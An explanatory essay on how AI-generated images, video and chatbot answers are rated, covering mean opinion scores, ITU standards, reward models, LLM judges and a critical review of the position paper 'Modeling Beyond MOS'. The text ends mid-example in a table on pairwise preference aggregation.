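# Judging AI-Generated Content by Reasons and Context Instead of Average Human Ratings

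## How generated content is rated, and how automatic evaluators learn from the ratings

Developers of generative AI systems usually judge the quality of the text, images, video and speech their systems produce by asking people to rate it. Several raters each score an item, most often from 1 to 5, and researchers average the scores. Specialists in images, video and speech call this average the mean opinion score, or MOS. Because hiring people to rate every item would be too expensive, developers also use the ratings to train automatic evaluators, which are models that score or compare generated content in place of people. These evaluators rank competing systems, filter training data and often supply the signal from which new generators learn. Some researchers, including Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2025) in *Modeling Beyond MOS*, now think the average carries too little information for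 all these uses.

### From a room of viewers to one number

The rules for rating tests come mostly from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for broadcasting and telephony. Its standard for television pictures is BT.500, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). A companion standard for multimedia video, P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, got a new edition in July 2026.

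Under BT.500, the organisers recruit at least 15 observers, none of them closely involved in developing the system under test. They must label a study with fewer observers "informal". They check everyone's eyesight and colour vision, dim the room, and fix the screen's brightness and the viewing distance. They explain the rating scale and the likely kinds of fault, using practice pictures that do not appear in the test. A session lasts at most half an hour, with the items in random order. The organisers discard the scores for the first five or so items, which are included only to let observers' opinions settle.

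For each item the observer picks a word. In P.910, as the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation, 2011* (2011) sets out, the words are Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor and Bad, and they stand for 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The observer sees one item at a time and compares it with nothing. Then comes the arithmetic. If N people rate an item and u₁, u₂, … are their scores, the average rating is

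ū = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

and BT.500 requires a 95% confidence interval beside it, ū ± 1.96 × S/√N, where S is the standard deviation of the scores.

*Quality Prediction of AI Generated Images and Videos* (Ghildyal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discusses an image that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from a prompt about a character roaming bustling streets. The picture is attractive, with a setting that looks like Times Square and impressive reflections in the puddles. But the neon signs are gibberish, and the character is alone on the street even though the prompt called for bustling streets.

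Suppose fifteen people rate this image, and five give it a 5, seven a 4, one a 3 and two a 2. The average is 4.0, or "Good", and the standard deviation is 1, which makes the interval 4.0 ± 0.5. If a very large number of similar people rated the image, their average would probably lie between 3.5 and 4.5. The interval describes only the average, so although a hundred more raters would narrow it, a reader of the results still wouldn't know that anything was odd about the signs.

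BT.500 also describes how to discard unreliable observers. For each person, analysts count the scores that fall far above the item's average (two standard deviations, if the scores are roughly normally distributed) and the scores that fall equally far below it. They drop the person if these outliers make up more than 5% of that person's scores and the two counts are fairly close. The rule therefore removes erratic raters, but it would keep someone who consistently marked down every picture with garbled text, because that person's scores would deviate in only one direction. Those scores would still count for only one fifteenth of the average.

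In its standard, ITU considers it inappropriate to read most scores in absolute terms, because they shift with the range of items in a session. The street scene that scored 4.0 among smeared, broken pictures might have scored 3.5 among better ones.

### Telephones and television

The method was developed for equipment that carried other people's content. In the late 1950s, a study group under the US Federal Communications Commission drew up a six-grade scale for television pictures, from excellent to unviewable, according to Next TV's *A History of Picture Quality*. Bell Laboratories did much the same with telephone calls, for network planning. *Models for the Subjective Effects of Loss, Noise, and Talker Echo* (1976) draws on several thousand test calls, including some ordinary business calls by the laboratory's staff. After each call, the caller rated the connection as excellent, good,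 fair, poor or unsatisfactory. ITU issued the first version of BT.500 in 1974. Its standard for telephone speech, P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), is still in force.

An average suits that job because an engineer deciding how much noise to allow on a million telephone lines needs to know what callers in general will tolerate. Nobody needed to rate the meaning of the call, either. The words came from the person at the other end and the network could only blur or drop them, so a false statement heard clearly was no fault of the connection. A generator produces the content as well as the signal, so the old question works less well.

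Average ratings became common for practical reasons. Standard procedures let laboratories exchange results. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences reviewed the alternatives in 2011 and favoured the plain five-point scale because it was quick, people found it easy, and different laboratories got nearly the same answers with it. A single number per item also fits into a table, and later into a training set. By 2016, according to *QoE Beyond the MOS* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues), practically all the literature on users' quality of experience used mean opinion scores. The standard procedures for collecting them spread more slowly. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers on synthetic speech and found that most did not report the scale's labels or the instructions to listeners, and that many left it unclear whether people had rated naturalness or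 overall quality.

### Choosing between two items

The main alternative to scoring is comparison, and ITU's standards include several versions of it. In one, the viewer sees an original and then a processed copy, and rates how annoying the damage is. This method is of little use for a picture generated from a prompt, because there is no original. In pair comparison, the viewer sees two versions and picks the better one. When raters must pick one even if both seem reasonable, the task is a forced-choice rating.

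Suppose Stable Diffusion makes a second street scene, slightly soft in focus, with signs that spell real words. Fifteen people see the two pictures side by side, and nine prefer the sharp one. An analyst can record that the sharp one won 60% of the choices, but many datasets keep only that it won.

When people compare items, they don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. Comparison is the common way to collect opinions on chatbot answers, for which "Good" and "Fair" are hard to define. It also scales well. In the overview by Ghildyal and colleagues, the preference datasets Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward have about 500,000 and 137,000 entries, while AGIQA-3K, whose images have finer-grained scores, has 2,982. Some of the early datasets had only one person's judgement per item, far fewer than the fifteen in BT.500.

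### Three families of automatic evaluator

Image and video quality models are the oldest family of automatic evaluators. Well-known ones such as SSIM and VMAF measure how much a compressed picture or video differs from the original. For generated pictures, researchers need a model that works from the picture alone, which they usually train on average ratings. The training set pairs each image with its average rating. If the model predicts 3.1 from the pixels of the street scene and the label is 4.0, the squared error is 0.81. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce such errors across the whole set.

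Researchers use average ratings both to train the model and to test it. For the test, they hold back some rated images and check whether the model puts them in the same order as the average ratings do. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation (SRCC), which converts the scores in each list to ranks and then correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that they are barely related. Only order counts, so a model that scores from 0 to 100 can still reach 1 against ratings from 1 to 5.

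Reward models are automatic evaluators whose scores train another model. Most of them learn from comparisons. The usual recipe gives every item a hidden score r and assumes that the probability of people preferring item A to item B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two items have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. When one item scores a point higher, the predicted share choosing it rises to about 73%. Training raises the score of the item people picked and lowers the score of the other, until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. For text, the model scores an answer together with the question that prompted it. For images, Ghildyal and colleagues describe HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, which are all meant to predict which generated pictures people prefer.

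In reinforcement learning, a generator produces many outputs, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the generator moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

Researchers usually test a reward model by its outcome accuracy, the share of comparisons held out of training in which it gives the higher score to the item people picked. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

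The third family consists of general-purpose language models that developers use as judges. The developer gives the model instructions ("score this answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10", or "which of these two images fits the prompt better?") and the content, and the model returns a verdict. Often it first writes a reasoning chain, which is text that leads up to the verdict. Such a judge needs no rating data to start, though developers may tune it further on human scores or choices. They check it with the measures already described, using rank correlation if it gives scores and outcome accuracy if it picks winners. To judge pictures, the model must accept images as well as text. Ghildyal and colleagues see promise in these larger models because they can describe what is wrong with a picture, which a model that outputs only a number cannot do.

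The families overlap, because a judge's verdicts and an image quality model's output can both serve as rewards.

### What happens to the gibberish sign

The training set stores the street scene as an image file and the number 4.0. Given a new picture of a crisp, wet street with nonsense lettering over the shop doors, the trained model predicts a score close to 4, which is correct by the standards of its training. If the model had given the original scene 2.5 during training because of the malformed letters, the squared error would have been 2.25, and training would have pushed the prediction back up. Comparison data have the same effect. An evaluator that ranks the softer picture with legible signs higher loses a point of outcome accuracy, because nine of fifteen people chose the other picture.

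If most of the fifteen raters had read the signs and been bothered by them, the average would have been nearer 2, and the model might have learned that such pictures are bad. How often raters notice such problems is an empirical question. But whatever scores they give, the average leaves out three kinds of information.

Most obviously, the label 4.0 does not record the error itself. Gibberish on a sign is a semantic error (a fault of meaning rather than blur or noise), like a false statement in an essay or a sixth finger on a hand. An image with perfect signs and a little grain could get the same score.

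There is also no record of what the picture was for. It may be excellent as a mood sketch for a film but useless to a shopkeeper who wanted her own name in the neon. Context is information about the user, the purpose and the conditions of use, and the fifteen raters had none. Ghildyal and colleagues make the same point with the example of a six-legged horse, which is a defect unless somebody asked for it.

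The average, 60 divided by 15, also hides each rater's reason, or rationale. One of the two people who gave a 2 may have done so after reading the signs, and the other because they disliked the colours. Some of the fives may be for the puddles.

### Current work on rating methods

The standards bodies know that the old questions fit generated media badly. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), an international body of researchers from companies and universities, runs a project called *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)*, which aims to standardise both the tests with people and the automatic measures. Its organisers want to replace the instruction "Rate the quality of this video" with narrower questions about qualities such as translation accuracy, lip-sync, style, consistency with the prompt, and overall plausibility. This would help most with the error, since a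 rater who is asked about plausibility is more likely to look at the signs, and less with the purpose. VQEG lists among the difficulties that users have different expectations and disagree about what following a prompt means. Averaging the answers to each question would also still leave out the raters' reasons.

Other members of the group are working on the problem of averaging ratings. At the December 2025 meeting, Lohic Fotio Tiotsop of the Politecnico di Torino presented a model that predicts how an individual viewer will judge an image, instead of predicting the mean rating (Gutiérrez and Brunnström, 2026). The generated-content project held its first meeting in May 2025, with talks on automatic dubbing, AI-generated 360-degree images and what goes on in people's minds when they use the five-point scale (Gutiérrez and Brunnström, 2026). The project was on the agenda again in Krakow in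 May 2026.

ITU has also begun work on quality assessment for AI. In September 2026, China submitted *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video* (2026) to ITU's broadcasting arm. The telecommunication arm is developing *Objective quality assessment method for QoE in multimodal interaction with AI applications* (working name P.AI-MOS), a standard for automatic measurement that it expects to finish in 2027.

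## The argument that an average rating is not enough

Kerkouri and colleagues posted the position paper *Modeling Beyond MOS* in May 2025. They ran no experiments and took their evidence from other people's studies. Their argument covers images, video and sound, but not chatbot answers.

They would keep average ratings as a baseline, and they grant that an average is enough in constrained settings. They object to a field in which evaluators learn from averages alone and researchers test them against averages alone.

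### The charges

The first examples are a novice streamer whose camera is badly framed and lit, a medical scan with a faint artefact that could mislead a doctor, and a generated picture that is sharp but contains nonsense text. All three might get the same average rating, yet each needs a different fix. Average ratings alone don't show an evaluator which attribute (framing, noise, lettering) lowered the score.

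The model also can't account for viewing conditions, because its inputs don't include the screen, the distance or the task. Its predictions therefore reflect the assumptions of the laboratory that collected the ratings or, if it was trained on several datasets, a mix of assumptions that may not fit any viewer's situation.

Kerkouri and colleagues also distrust rank correlation as a test. A high correlation with average ratings shows that a model has matched the averages, but not whether it understands why one fault is worse than another. They add that models learn to penalise blur, noise and compression blocks because these are common, but miss extra limbs and garbled text because these are rare.

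A small calculation supports their argument about rare errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated images have a fault so bad that raters put them at the very bottom. An evaluator orders the other 980 perfectly but cannot detect the fault, so it places the 20 in the middle of the list, about 500 places too high. Its rank correlation with the average ratings is still 0.97, which most researchers would consider a very good result. Better ratings wouldn't help, because the raters caught every bad image and the averages reflect that. Somebody has to score the 20 images separately, as in the "semantic stress tests" that Kerkouri's team ask for.

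An average also hides disagreement. An average of 3 can mean that everyone found a picture mediocre, or that half the raters loved it and half hated it. The best support for distinguishing the two cases is a comparison in a paper that Kerkouri and colleagues cite, though they omit the comparison itself. In that paper, *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) collected at least 120 ratings from crowd workers for each of 10,073 photographs from the web. They also compared the crowd with 11 freelance photographers on a separate set of 187 images. On 137 of these, the crowd's average was close enough to the photographers' that it could have come from another panel of photographers.

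The crowd rated 27 of the other 50 lower, and 11 of those had a shallow depth of field, meaning a sharp subject against a blurred background. Crowd workers tended to see heavy blur as a defect, while the photographers saw it as an artistic effect. Neither group was careless, and an average of their ratings would not describe either group's opinion.

Hosu and colleagues had also screened their crowd. Workers had to answer at least 70% of the test questions roughly as the photographers had, and the team removed people whose scores correlated poorly with the provisional averages. This is a sensible defence against random clicking, but it presumably also removed some honest dissenters before the team computed the final averages.

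The remaining objection is that a model cannot learn to explain its judgments from an average rating. Kerkouri and colleagues consider this limitation untenable in medicine and driving, where someone must be able to check the model's judgment. An average rating plainly contains no reasons, but developers can get them from other sources, and some had already started to. *Depicting Beyond Scores* (2024), which Kerkouri and colleagues do not cite, introduced an evaluator that describes and compares images in words, along with training data collected for the purpose. *Exploring Rich Subjective Quality Information for Image Quality Assessment in the Wild* (2024) still used numbers, but presented a model that predicts the distribution and spread of the ratings as well as their mean.

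### Checking the citations

The position paper is dense with figures from other studies, and several of them do not match the originals.

The worst case concerns video games. Kerkouri and colleagues write that no-reference metrics (which need no original to compare with) "such as VMAF" underrate gameplay frames that are sharp but empty of meaning. They add that a model guided by scene content gained 0.15 in rank correlation. But VMAF does need an original, as they state a few paragraphs earlier. Their source, *Semantically-Aware Game Image Quality Assessment* (Zhu, Edithal and colleagues, 2025), also describes VMAF as needing a reference and never tests it.

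The gain of 0.15 isn't in that paper either. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on footage from a racing game, with and without information about the scene, and the rank correlation was 0.986 both times. Scene information only made the predictions steadier. The researchers had no human ratings, so they used the game's graphics settings, from "very low" to "extreme", as stand-ins for quality. One of their recommendations is to collect average ratings.

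The position paper also attributes two claims to Hosu and colleagues that do not appear in the main text of their paper. The first is that models with a correlation of about 0.92 on curated datasets fall below 0.70 on the KonIQ-10k photographs. The nearest figure in the main text is 0.921, the rank correlation that Hosu's best model achieved on KonIQ-10k itself. Four of the seven older methods they tested did score below 0.70, but these had been retrained on KonIQ-10k, so their scores do not show a failure to transfer from one dataset to another. The second claim is that raters' standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 points per image.

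A further claim, that models trained on average ratings routinely give high marks to hallucinated text, is attributed to "Liu and Bovik". But the reference is to a 2011 paper by Moorthy and Bovik on the statistics of natural scenes, which came out years before text-to-image generators.

Other citations are accurate but don't fully support the argument. Evaluators do perform worse on new datasets. Yang, Peltoketo and Kämäräinen (2019), in *CNN-based Cross-dataset No-reference Image Quality Assessment*, report significant drops, but their new architecture and training procedure did clearly better, so the labels can't be the whole problem. The score of Hosu and colleagues' best model fell from 0.921 to 0.825 on another collection of photographs. They suggest this happened because that collection's images had been stretched out of their original proportions, a fault that was rare in the model's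 training data.

The evidence about semantic errors has a more serious weakness. Kerkouri and colleagues cite studies in which evaluators that take meaning into account gain more than 0.20 in rank correlation on generated images. But such gains are usually measured against average human ratings. If attention to meaning brings a model's predictions closer to those averages, the averages must already reflect meaning to some degree, and the older evaluators missed it for another reason. A likely reason, given in the position paper itself, is that older datasets contain virtually no images with garbled text or misplaced limbs. In that case, collecting plain average ratings of newer images would fix much of the problem. To find out what the average itself misses, researchers have to compare ratings with an independent check of the content.

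These problems do not refute the argument, because most of its criticisms of averages follow from what an average is and need no citation. However, the paper does not reliably show how much harm the averages do.

### What they would build instead

Kerkouri and colleagues want an evaluator that receives the purpose, the user's role and the viewing conditions along with the image. It would be a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and it might also take in data on where people look and where the image has faults. It would reason in steps, each tied to something visible in the image. For example, if its output describes a licence plate as unreadable, the model must have attended to the plate, and the plate must be unreadable in the image.

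The output would have four parts: a score for the stated purpose, a written rationale, an attention map of the regions the model relied on, and a map of the faults. For the street scene, the shopkeeper who wanted her name in neon might get a 1.5, a sentence about the lettering, and two maps highlighting the signs. The film-maker might get a 4.5 for the same file.

Such an evaluator needs different training data, and the annotation scheme for that data is the most concrete part of the proposal. The right-hand column shows the scheme applied to the street scene. The values are invented, except for the distribution of ratings, which is the one that produced the average of 4.0.

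| What the dataset holds | How it works | For the street scene |
|---|---|---|
| Scores per scenario | A separate score for each purpose, device and setting, which raters know in advance | 4.5 as a mood sketch, 1.5 as a shop sign |
| Ratings by role | Raters judge as, say, a radiologist, a video editor or an ordinary user | Film-makers' and shopkeepers' scores kept apart |
| Rationales | A short justification or checklist, for a representative subset of items | "Can't read the signs" |
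| Semantic-error flags | A mark for any fault of meaning, whatever the score | Gibberish text; street too empty for the prompt |
| Full distributions | Every score, or at least a histogram, for each scenario and role | Five 5s, seven 4s, one 3, two 2s |

The flags seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. They take a rater seconds and record the error directly, whereas a score might not reflect it.

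The case for ratings by role is weaker, because the proposal is to assign roles to annotators. The photographers in the study by Hosu and colleagues saw the blur as artistic because photography was their trade, and a crowd worker told to play a photographer might not. Kerkouri and colleagues go further and suggest simulated raters, which are models with different personas that produce scores and reasons. These would be cheap, but they add no human judgement, and the complaint is that too little of it gets into the data.

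Hosu and colleagues had already trained networks on full rating distributions and on averages, and found that neither was clearly better. On the second photo collection, the best network trained on distributions reached 0.836, against 0.825 for their chosen model trained on averages. But they measured only how well each network predicted the average rating. Kerkouri's team expect training on distributions to produce an evaluator that can flag content likely to divide people, and this comparison could hardly have revealed that benefit.

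### Four objections and the replies

Kerkouri and colleagues consider the objection that an average rating is sufficient. They agree that it is in constrained settings, but argue that medical imaging and autonomous driving need more. This is reasonable, though they never say where a constrained setting ends, and most developers will think their own setting is constrained.

Better evidence has since come from work on image restoration, in which software repairs blurred or damaged pictures. In *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the results of two restoration systems, SUPIR and HAT. Overall, SUPIR did at least as well as HAT 83.5% of the time, but for hand-drawn scenes HAT did at least as well as SUPIR 77.7% of the time. Someone who used the overall figure to choose a system for restoring old comics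 would have picked the one people liked less for hand-drawn images. The 77.7% figure is still an aggregate, though over a narrower set of pictures. The result therefore supports averaging within sensible groups, which is a much smaller reform than adding rationales and attention maps.

One objection is that users only need a score. The reply is that radiologists need to check automatic verdicts and that people who make content learn from feedback they can interpret. This shows a demand for explanations, but not that the available explanations are good. *Zoom-IQA* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that existing vision-language evaluators often reason unreliably. A fluent wrong reason may do more harm than a bare number, because people are more likely to believe it. The proposal is better than the reply suggests, because it demands visible evidence at each step,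 which is meant to prevent this harm.

One objection is that reasoning-based evaluation takes too much computing power. Kerkouri and colleagues point to designs that activate only part of a network for each input, which they say save more than 50%, and to small add-on modules that supply reasoning on demand. But *Reasoning as Representation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy use and delay of reasoning-based image evaluators orders of magnitude above those of earlier models. If an evaluator uses a hundred times as much energy, halving that still leaves it using fifty times as much. The useful part of the reply is a tiered system, with a plain score for low-risk uses and full reasoning where the stakes justify it.

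The reply also doesn't address how hard the labels would be to collect. Elsewhere, the paper suggests some ways to reduce the work, such as collecting rationales for only a subset of items and using a preliminary model to choose which items experts should re-rate. But rating the 10,073 photographs for three scenarios and three roles, with 15 raters per photograph in each of the nine combinations, would still take about 1.36 million ratings. That is not far above the 1.2 million that Hosu and colleagues collected in three weeks, but each average would rest on 15 people instead of 120. If one of the roles is radiologist and the organisers want actual radiologists, they must find enough of them willing to supply some 450,000 ratings.

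*Subjective judgements can't be standardised.* The reply to this objection is strong. Usability researchers have long turned subjective judgements into repeatable protocols, and Kerkouri and colleagues cite the ISO 9241 standard as an example. They could also have cited ITU's BT.500.

Choosing the scenarios and roles will be harder than writing the protocol. Two laboratories that choose differently will get results they can't compare, and the five-point scale was adopted in large part to make results comparable. Incomplete reporting is already a problem. Kirkland and colleagues found that most papers on synthetic speech didn't even report the labels on the scale, and a study with nine combinations of scenario and role has far more to report.

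### Position papers of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. Two position papers from 2026 make similar arguments, but each disagrees with Kerkouri and colleagues on an important point.

Yu and colleagues criticise automatic metrics and call for more human judgement. Of 26 image restoration systems published from 2014 to 2025, they found that 25 had reported results for PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original, and only five had a user study. They also show that a simple sharpening filter can raise scores from learned evaluators such as MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA without making the pictures look better, and that such evaluators fail to recognise deliberate background blur. Both MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA were trained partly on the KonIQ-10k ratings, in which crowd workers had marked down that kind of blur. The failure to recognise deliberate blur may therefore come from the averaged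 human ratings as much as from the models.

They want benchmark organisers to drop single-score leaderboards and report results by type of scene. But they also call for a public platform where people choose between two images without knowing which system made each one. The platform would use these choices to rank the systems by Elo rating, the method used for chess players, which gives each system one number with no reasons attached. It would collect many more people's opinions but discard much of the same information as a single-score leaderboard.

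Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Image Quality Assessment through the Lens of Task Utility*, cite Kerkouri's paper and extend its point about context to robots and drones. They write the usual evaluator as Q(I), a score that depends only on the image I, and propose Q(I | T, C), which also depends on the task T and the circumstances C. Suppose a drone takes two photographs of a bridge, one with a smeared sky but clear concrete, and another that is crisp throughout but misses the damaged surface. An engineer looking for cracks needs the first, while a tourist office would choose the second. Q(I) can rank the photographs in only one order, which will be wrong for one of these users, but Q(I | T, C) can rank them correctly for both. The argument is valid, but it proves only that a good conditional evaluator could do better, and a model given the task description might still use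 it poorly.

Zha and colleagues would then judge the evaluator by whether the task succeeded. This avoids much of the difficulty about subjective opinions, because whether the drone's pictures reveal the crack is a matter of fact. It works only where there is an outcome to check, which is not the case for a mood sketch for a film. They acknowledge that their approach needs more computing power and that rationales without visual support would create new kinds of failure. They also want evaluators to be able to withhold a judgement when unsure, an option that the five-point scale does not give human raters.

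## What averaging does to a set of judgements

Averaging reduces the random error found in every rating test. A rater may be tired, click the wrong button or hesitate between a 3 and a 4. If these slips are independent and as likely to raise a score as to lower it, they mostly cancel out. The typical error that remains, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of raters. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the standard error is 0.2 points with 25 raters and 0.1 points with 100.

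Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, collected figures from 18 rating tests, 14 of them on speech. The variance of the scores for a single item averaged 0.64, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.8. Because average ratings contain noise, even an automatic evaluator that measured every item's true quality exactly would not correlate perfectly with them. They calculated that the highest correlation to expect from such an evaluator was 0.86 in a test with three or four raters per clip, and 0.99 in some tests with more than 20. A developer whose evaluator scores 0.86 on the first of these tests probably cannot raise that score much.

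The calculation assumes that the mean rating approaches an item's true quality as ratings accumulate. Pieper and Voran call this a "very defensible axiom". It is defensible for noise on a telephone line, but less so for the street scene with the gibberish signs. Suppose film-makers give the scene 4.5 on average and shopkeepers give it 1.5. The mean will converge on 3.0 if the panel has equal numbers of each, and on 3.9 if 80% are film-makers. Adding raters makes either figure more precise, but neither is the true quality of the picture. Adding raters also doesn't correct a mistake that almost everyone makes, such as overlooking the signs.

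An average is therefore enough when raters judge the same thing for the same purpose and someone has to make a single decision for all of them. It was enough for the telephone engineers, and it is enough for a developer choosing between two generators after a thousand varied prompts who only needs to know which one people like better overall.

### Disagreement

Ten scores of 3 have the same average as five 1s and five 5s, but the standard deviations are 0 and 2. If these are customer ratings, a company with the first set has ten lukewarm customers, while a company with the second has five delighted customers and five who may leave. This is why Hoßfeld and colleagues argue that a mean alone is often not enough for companies that provide services or content.

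There is a limit to how much disagreement an average can conceal. Every score u on the five-point scale satisfies (u − 1)(5 − u) ≥ 0. Averaging that expression over all the raters and rearranging it gives, for a mean of m,

variance ≤ (m − 1)(5 − m)

When the mean is 3, the variance can be at most 4, which the evenly split panel reaches. When the mean is 4, the variance can be at most 3. The fifteen scores for the street scene have a variance of 0.93, or 31% of that maximum. Raters can disagree only slightly when the mean is near either end of the scale, and the mean can be 5 only if everyone gives a 5.

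In 2011 Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger proposed that real ratings follow a scaled-down version of this curve. Their hypothesis, usually called the SOS hypothesis (for "standard deviation of opinion scores"), is that

variance = a × (m − 1)(5 − m)

with a single value of a for each rating test. They fitted the curve to 28 sets of results, and the median value of a was 0.24. If the hypothesis held exactly for every item, publishing the standard deviations would be pointless, because anyone could work them out from the means. But it describes the trend across a whole test, and individual items are scattered around the curve.

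The curve also has a mathematical flaw. When a mean falls between two whole numbers, the raters can't all have given the same score, so the variance has a minimum above zero as well as a maximum. For a mean of 1.2 the minimum is 0.16, but with a = 0.15 the formula gives 0.11, which is impossible. In *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, Pieper and Voran (2026) show that any value of a below 0.25 causes this problem somewhere on the scale. They fitted the old curve to 16 datasets and got values from 0.145 to 0.255, all but one of them too low. Their replacement multiplies the maximum by a second parabola instead of a constant, which makes the curve flatter in the middle and lets it stay within the limits.

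These fits are mildly reassuring about averages. Pieper and Voran calculate that values of a above 0.54 would suggest that the raters had split into separate camps, and none of the 16 datasets came close. In one speech test, 67 of the 240 clips received only two neighbouring scores, even with about 28 raters per clip. But most of these datasets are speech tests, and people have little reason to want different things from a telephone line. Pieper and Voran would regard frequent splits between 1s and 5s as a sign of a badly designed test or careless raters. With generated pictures, the raters may instead have had different uses in mind. Kerkouri and colleagues take this view when they call disagreement information rather than noise.

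### Ordered labels and distances

Raters choose words, which are then converted to numbers. Seufert (2019), in *Fundamental Advantages of Considering Quality of Experience Distributions over Mean Opinion Scores*, objects that the words have an order but no known distances between them. The arithmetic mean treats the step from Bad to Poor as equal to the step from Fair to Good, though nobody has shown that it is. Percentages are worse, because a 100% improvement moves a Bad item up one category, to Poor, but moves a Poor item up two, to Good.

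The numbers assigned to the rating words can change which item wins. Suppose everyone rates one picture Fair, while half the raters call another picture Poor and the other half call it Excellent. With the usual numbers, the second picture wins by 3.5 to 3.0. If the five words stood for 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 instead, which keeps them in the same order, the first would win by 4.0 to 3.5.

Seufert suggests a comparison that does not depend on the numbers assigned to the rating categories. One item clearly beats another if, for every category, the share of raters who chose that category or a better one is at least as large for the first item as for the second. Decision theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance. The first item then has at least as high a mean under any numbering that keeps the categories in order.

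He illustrates it with real ratings of three items from an online study, which averaged 1.49, 2.39 and 2.79. The second and third items both dominate the first. The third does not dominate the second, because 19% of its raters chose Bad, against 18% for the second. The objection is technically correct here but makes little practical difference, because the second item would have the higher mean only if the step from Bad to Poor were about 30 times as large as each of the other steps. When two items have clearly different averages and similar spreads, the mean will usually order them correctly. It is less reliable when one item divides people and the other does not, as with the two pictures.

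### Averaging over the test set

Rank correlation can stay high when an evaluator misses a rare fault, as the earlier example with 1,000 images showed. It can also stay high when the evaluator's first choice is terrible. Suppose an evaluator ranks 100 images. It puts 98 of them in the correct order but places the two worst at the top. Spearman's formula for n items is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

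The images that belong in places 99 and 100 are in places 1 and 2, so each is off by 98, and together they add 2 × 98² = 19,208. The other 98 images have each slipped two places, which adds 98 × 2² = 392. The squared differences sum to 19,600, so the correlation is 1 − 117,600/999,900, or 0.88.

Yet a developer who used this evaluator to pick one image out of the hundred would publish one of the two worst. An evaluator that misplaced every image by about 14 places would probably pick quite a good one, but it would get the same correlation, because the correlation doesn't distinguish between a few large errors and many small ones.

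Something similar happens with language models used as judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. Across all the answers, the Pearson correlation was 0.47. But using GPT-5's scores to pick the best of the four answers to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

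This happens because some prompts get better answers than others. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores, and slightly more in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts. A judge can match that part of the variation without knowing which of four answers is best. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so it gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs it should have separated.

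Asking the judge to choose between two answers worked better. On 7,000 pairs, the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%, though about 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer. People may benefit from direct comparison too. In *AIGV-Assessor*, Wang, Duan and colleagues give an example in which 20 observers rated two generated videos. The first got sixteen ratings of Excellent and four of Good, and the second got fifteen and five. The averages were almost the same, at 4.80 and 4.75, yet all 20 observers preferred the first video when they saw the two together. This is a single example, chosen to show why a new dataset needed comparisons, but the effect is plausible because a five-point scale can't record small differences between good videos.

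### What pairwise choices add up to

Comparisons avoid the problem of distances between words, but a reward model still has to combine different people's choices into one score per item. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out how it does this when raters differ in ways the model cannot observe. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is, what they want the content for, or which instructions they were following.

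Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks items by Borda count, not by their average value to the raters. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point for every rival a voter ranks below them. For generated content, an item's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the items it could be compared with. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each item any score. Real models have to generalise from limited data, so they follow the rule only approximately.

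The proof is short. Write p(A, C) for the share of raters who choose A over C, and σ(r_A − r_C) for the share that the reward model predicts from the two scores. Training stops improving the fit when a small change to any score makes no difference to the error. For item A, this condition works out as

sum over all other items C of [σ(r_A − r_C) − p(A, C)] = 0

In other words, the average share that the model predicts for A must equal the average share that A actually wins, which is its Borda count. Suppose B had a higher Borda count than A but a score no higher than A's. An item's predicted shares rise with its own score, so the model would predict an average share for B no higher than A's. That contradicts the condition, so B must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation back to the mathematician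 Ernst Zermelo, whose work long predates reward models.

With two items, the Borda count ranks them by majority vote. Let A be the sharp street scene with gibberish signs and B the softer one with legible signs. Suppose 60% of users need only the atmosphere, and value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% need to read the signs, and value A at 0 and B at 1.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
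| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 | B |
| Mean value | 0.36 | 0.70 | A, by 60 to 40 |

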